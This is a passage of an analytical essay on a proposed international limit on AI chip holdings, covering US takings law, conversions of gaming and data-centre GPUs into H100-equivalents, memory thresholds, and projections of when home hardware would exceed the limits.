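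An order to keep chips switched off looks more like regulation. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines so that miners would move to more urgent work. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that this was not a taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. A long shutdown would hurt chip owners more than mine owners, because gold stays in the ground while an AI chip is useful for only a few years. That loss would count in the owner's favor under *Penn Central*. But the Court wrote in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of movable property should be aware that new regulations might make it worthless.

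Registration is the easiest duty to defend because the owner keeps the chips and can go on using them, as with a registered car. Inspections are somewhat harder to defend. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found a taking when California gave union organizers a right to enter farms, but it distinguished this from ordinary health and safety inspections. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, would also usually require inspectors to get consent or a warrant before entering a private home.

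The government might make inspections a condition of keeping a large set of chips. Courts have allowed similar conditions for dangerous products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court let the government require pesticide makers to disclose valuable data in return for permission to sell. The Court ruled the other way in the raisin growers' case because it considered raisins "a healthy snack" rather than a dangerous product like pesticides. A chip owner's case could depend on whether judges believed that 17 H100s were dangerous in themselves.

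## Which owners would be caught

A lawsuit over 17 H100s would affect very few people, because hardly any private person owns an H100. Most private owners have gaming cards, older data-center chips or desktop computers, so they would have to work out how many H100s their hardware equals. The book's limit is eight H100s. MIRI's draft agreement covers any set of chips that exceeds either 16 H100-equivalents or, since the 2026 revision prompted by distributed training, 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

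### Converting other chips into H100s

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its listed speed, in trillions of FLOP/s, times the bit length. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the RTX 5090, its top gaming card of early 2025, performs up to 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second, not counting the doubling for skipped zeros:

419 × 16 = 6,704

6,704 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 0.42 H100-equivalents

A person could therefore own 37 RTX 5090s, and the 38th would exceed 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's rule of thumb gives a higher figure, 48 to 160 home computers, because most consumer hardware is slower than the RTX 5090.

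The conversion favors the card. When the card keeps its running totals at 32-bit precision, its 16-bit speed falls to 209.5 trillion operations per second, about a fifth of an H100's. But with the same 32-bit totals, it can do 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which again gives a TPP of 6,704 (1,676 × 4). The figure of 0.42 therefore stands if officials follow the export rule and use a chip's highest TPP.

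The table shows the most chips of each type a person could own under each limit. The book gives no formula for other chips, so the column for eight H100s assumes the same conversion. Parentheses mark gaming cards, whose memory may not count.

| Chip | H100-equivalents each | Within 8 H100s | Within 16 H100-equivalents | Within 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | 0.12 | 66 | 132 | (128) |
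| RTX 4090 | 0.33 | 23 | 47 | (53) |
| RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 18 | 37 | (40) |
| A100, 80 GB | 0.32 | 25 | 50 | 16 |
| H100 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| B300 | 3.4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, exposes a gap in the draft's definitions. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed "or" by TPP, which give the same answer for an H100. A Rubin chip performs 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second but 17,500 trillion 8-bit ones, according to NVIDIA, so its 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed:

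16-bit: 4,000 × 16 = 64,000, or 4.0 H100-equivalents

8-bit: 17,500 × 8 = 140,000, or 8.8 H100-equivalents

If the higher figure is used, a single Rubin chip has more capacity than the eight H100s in the book, and two Rubin chips exceed the draft's limit. If the lower figure is used, an owner could have three Rubin chips, and a fourth would exceed the draft's limit by 1 percent. The drafters would have to choose which figure to use.

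Newer servers also separate a count of chips from a count of capacity. A server with eight H100s has 8 H100-equivalents and 640 gigabytes. NVIDIA's figures for its newer eight-chip servers give:

- 18 H100-equivalents and 1.4 terabytes for the B200;
- 27 and 2.1 terabytes for the B300;
- 71 and 2.3 terabytes for Rubin.

Each of these is a covered cluster by itself. Rahman argues that the memory limit would burden few people, partly because servers of this class have only 640 gigabytes. Servers with H100s or 80-gigabyte A100s do have that amount, but the ones Nvidia sells now have more.

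The book's wording, "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024", has a similar problem. Nvidia announced the B200 in March 2024, so the phrase could mean eight B200s, which have more capacity than the 16 H100s in the draft. The book's website avoids this by naming the H100.

### What it costs to exceed the limit

The drafters put the price of 16 H100s at $500,000 in 2025. Rahman's 2026 paper assumes a price of $25,000 per H100 for its model, or $400,000 for 16. That covers only the chips. Rahman multiplies by 1.64 for the servers and by 1.23 for the equipment that connects them, so a working cluster of 16 would cost about $807,000.

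An owner could also exceed the limit for less money. Rahman prices an 80-gigabyte A100 at $7,000, so 17 of them, enough to pass 1,280 gigabytes, would cost $119,000. Gaming cards are cheaper still. The RTX 5090 went on sale for $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*, so 38 would have cost about $76,000 at launch, plus the computers to put them in. That is a lot of money for a hobby, but a small business could easily spend it.

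At Rahman's prices, older data-center chips are much cheaper than newer ones only for their memory. An A100 costs about $22,000 per H100-equivalent of speed, which is not much less than the price of an H100. Per gigabyte of memory, it costs less than a third as much as an H100.

### Memory in ordinary desktop computers

A gaming card has its own memory, but in many desktop computers the main processor and the graphics processor share memory. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested four such desktops lent by Apple. Two had 512 gigabytes of memory each and two had 256, for a total of 1,536 gigabytes, and together the four cost just under $40,000. When connected by cable, they ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters that is too large for any one of them, at about 30 tokens (word fragments) per second.

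If shared memory counts, this stack is a covered cluster. Its speed is far below the limit, since each machine draws less than 250 watts and the four together use no more power than one or two H100s.

The draft's wording leaves open whether Geerling's stack of Mac Studios would count, as it does for gaming cards. But Rahman recommended limiting only high-bandwidth memory, and says film-rendering computers would stay under the limit because they use a different kind. The Mac Studio also uses a different kind, LPDDR5x (Weinbach, 2025, *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*), so on Rahman's reading the stack would not count.

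If shared memory counted, an office with 41 ordinary computers, each with 32 gigabytes of it, would have 1,312 gigabytes in one building and would need to declare the computers to an international body. MIRI says its thresholds should exclude most household and personal use, so it presumably does not intend this. Adding a phrase to the definition would settle whether shared memory counts.

But Rahman's reading leaves out hardware that is well suited to holding large models, which is what the memory limit restricts. A Mac Studio announced in August 2026 again has up to 512 gigabytes of shared memory and, according to Apple (2026), up to 4.3 times the peak AI computing speed of the model Geerling tested. Apple says four connected machines can run a model up to three times as fast as one, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple just announced the new Mac Studio with M5 Ultra*. Four with the maximum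 memory would have 2,048 gigabytes, which is 60 percent above the limit if shared memory counts toward it.

### Six owners

The table applies the limits to six owners. Geerling's stack is real, and the other holdings are invented examples.

| Owner | Hardware | H100-equivalents | Memory | 8 H100s | 16 H100-equivalents | 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer | 1 RTX 5090 | 0.4 | 32 GB | Under | Under | Under |
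| Home AI enthusiast | Geerling's 4 Mac Studios | Very few | 1,536 GB, shared | Under | Under | Over if shared memory counts |
| University group | 24 A100s in 3 servers | 7.6 | 1,920 GB | Just under | Under | Over |
| Start-up | 8 B200s in 1 server | 18 | 1,400 GB | Over | Over | Over |
| Film-rendering firm | 100 RTX 5090s | 42 | 3,200 GB | Over | Over | Over if gaming-card memory counts |
| Former cryptocurrency miner | 100 RTX 3080s | 12 | 1,000 GB | Over | Under | Under |

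A gamer with one RTX 5090 would be under every limit and would have nothing to declare. However, training a model with more than 10²² FLOP would require approval on any hardware. An RTX 5090 running continuously at half its top 8-bit speed would take about nine months to reach that threshold.

An enthusiast who prefers gaming cards to Macs would probably exceed their home's electrical capacity before reaching the limit. Eight RTX 5090s equal only 3.4 H100s, but they can draw 4,600 watts, while a standard American outlet supplies about 1,800. Reaching the limit would take 38 cards, which would draw almost 22,000 watts and require industrial wiring and substantial cooling.

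Under the original definition, the university group could have kept 50 A100s, but the memory limit reduces that to 16. The group would have to register all 24 of its A100s and probably move them to a shared facility, although together they are slower than eight H100s. Rahman's paper at one point gives 4,000 gigabytes as the registration threshold, which would exempt this group, but that figure contradicts the limit the paper recommends and is presumably a mistake.

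If MIRI is right that a well-funded university lab has about 16 H100-equivalents, an ordinary upgrade could take such a lab over the limit. Rahman notes that a research workstation with four to eight GPUs is well below the memory limit, but a lab may have ten workstations in the same building. With four RTX 4090s in each, the total is 13 H100-equivalents. Replacing those with RTX 5090s raises it to 17, and the lab would have a covered cluster without buying any data-center chips.

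Whether the start-up would be caught depends on when it bought its server. An older server with eight H100s would be exactly at the book's limit and at half of each of the draft's two limits, while a newer one with eight B200s would exceed all three. Seven B200s would fit within the draft's limits, but Nvidia supplies these chips on a single board of eight, and unplugging one wouldn't help because the draft counts unplugged chips. The start-up would have to put a B200 server in a declared facility and connect to it remotely. Many start-ups already use rented computing power remotely, so this would be less of a burden for the start-up than for the film-rendering firm.

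Film-rendering firms use graphics cards for their original purpose, drawing pictures. Rahman's assurance that these firms would stay below the limit concerns only the cards' memory. A firm with 100 RTX 5090s has more than twice the permitted capacity when measured by speed, and the draft applies to any chips that could be configured for AI. The firm would have to send its cards to a shared facility and work on its film files remotely. The draft also asks governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can, so the firm might not be able to move its storage machines there too. Its best hope is the promised annex that would define AI chips more precisely. The provisional definition covers chips designed "primarily" for AI but lists GPUs without exception.

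A former cryptocurrency miner could easily be over the limit without knowing it. Miners bought graphics cards in bulk, and some still have them in boxes. A hundred RTX 3080s are within the draft's limits, but 133 exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The cards count at full speed even if they are unplugged, broken or too poorly connected to train anything together. A miner with 150 of them would have to declare the six-year-old gaming cards and ask permission to scrap them. Such owners add almost nothing to the danger, and a minimum speed per chip would exempt most of them. The minimum would have to be low, however, or people could build large clusters out of chips just below it.

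### When home hardware would reach the limit

Some hobbyists object less to the present limit than to its later effects. In a discussion of Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, one reader described building a desktop computer in 2016 from old server parts, which were much cheaper than equally powerful new ones. The reader expected today's high-end chips to become affordable in the same way, and would accept a rule only if it applied to hardware too powerful to run at home and was not a fixed number that technology would overtake. The reader called a restriction on anything that runs from a normal 120-volt outlet "much too dystopian".

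Another reader replied that specialized AI chips and gaming cards develop along different paths, and a third that tomorrow's general hardware always outclasses today's specialized hardware. Nvidia's specifications partly support both. The RTX 4090 of 2022 has a slightly higher TPP than the A100 of 2020, so a gaming card overtook a leading data-center chip within about two years. But gaming cards, though improving, are falling further behind the best AI chips. The RTX 5090 of 2025 still has a far lower TPP than the H100 of 2022, and a Rubin chip has 21 times the 5090's TPP.

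A fixed limit depends on absolute speed, so the growing gap doesn't protect gamers forever. In standard graphics calculations, the RTX 4090 was 132 percent faster than the RTX 3090, and the RTX 5090 was only 27 percent faster than the RTX 4090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. TPP rose by almost the same proportions. Over the whole period, from September 2020 to January 2025, this comes to about 28 percent a year. If that rate continues, the time until a given number of top gaming cards reaches a limit is:

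years = ln(limit ÷ (number of cards × 0.42)) ÷ ln(1.28)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and years are counted from January 2025. The last column uses a much slower rate of 6 percent. After corresponding with the drafters, Rahman assumes that hardware would improve this slowly under the agreement, which restricts research into better AI chips.

| Top gaming cards in one home | 8 H100s, at 28% a year | 16 H100-equivalents, at 28% a year | 16 H100-equivalents, at 6% a year |
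|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 years | 6 years | 27 years |
| 4 | 6 years | 9 years | 39 years |
| 2 | 9 years | 12 years | 50 years |
| 1 | 12 years | 15 years | 62 years |

If gaming cards keep getting faster at recent rates, a fixed limit of 16 would catch enthusiasts with eight cards in about 2031 and a gamer with one top card in about 2039. An estimate based on prices gives a similar date. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys 37 percent more AI computing speed each year. If gaming cards followed that trend, exceeding the limit, which took $76,000 worth of cards in early 2025, would take $2,000 worth by about 2036.

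The 2039 date for a single card to equal 16 H100s may be too early. The RTX 5090 is faster than the RTX 3090 partly because it draws more power, 575 watts compared with 350. If efficiency improves only as fast as it did between those two cards, a card equal to 16 H100s would draw about 3,000 watts in 2039, more than the 1,800 watts a standard American outlet can supply. A limit of 16 is generous today by this measure, because one outlet can run only two H100s.

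Hobbyists who buy old servers would exceed the limit sooner than gamers. Companies replace AI chips after a few years, so they may begin to discard B200 servers around 2030, and buying just one would put a person over the limit. The draft's rules on transfers and salvage would probably stop the sale anyway, so the cheap secondhand server hardware this hobby depends on would mostly disappear from the market whatever the limit was.

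Another reader answered that only a tiny fraction of the world's population would lose something they care about, and that this matters little compared with a danger to the whole species. That is a fair description of a limit of 16 chips today. Home graphics cards also seem to be worth little for training now. One reader found that renting out an RTX 4070 for AI work would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the cost of the electricity.

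A falling limit is the bigger threat to ordinary buyers. The hobbyist wants a threshold that rises with technology, but the drafters expect to lower theirs as training methods improve. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year while gaming cards improved by 28 percent a year, a single top card would exceed it in less than three years. Rahman assumes slower progress under the agreement, with methods improving by 50 percent a year and hardware by 6 percent. Even then, if the limit were lowered in step with better methods, a gamer with one top card would exceed it in about eight years.
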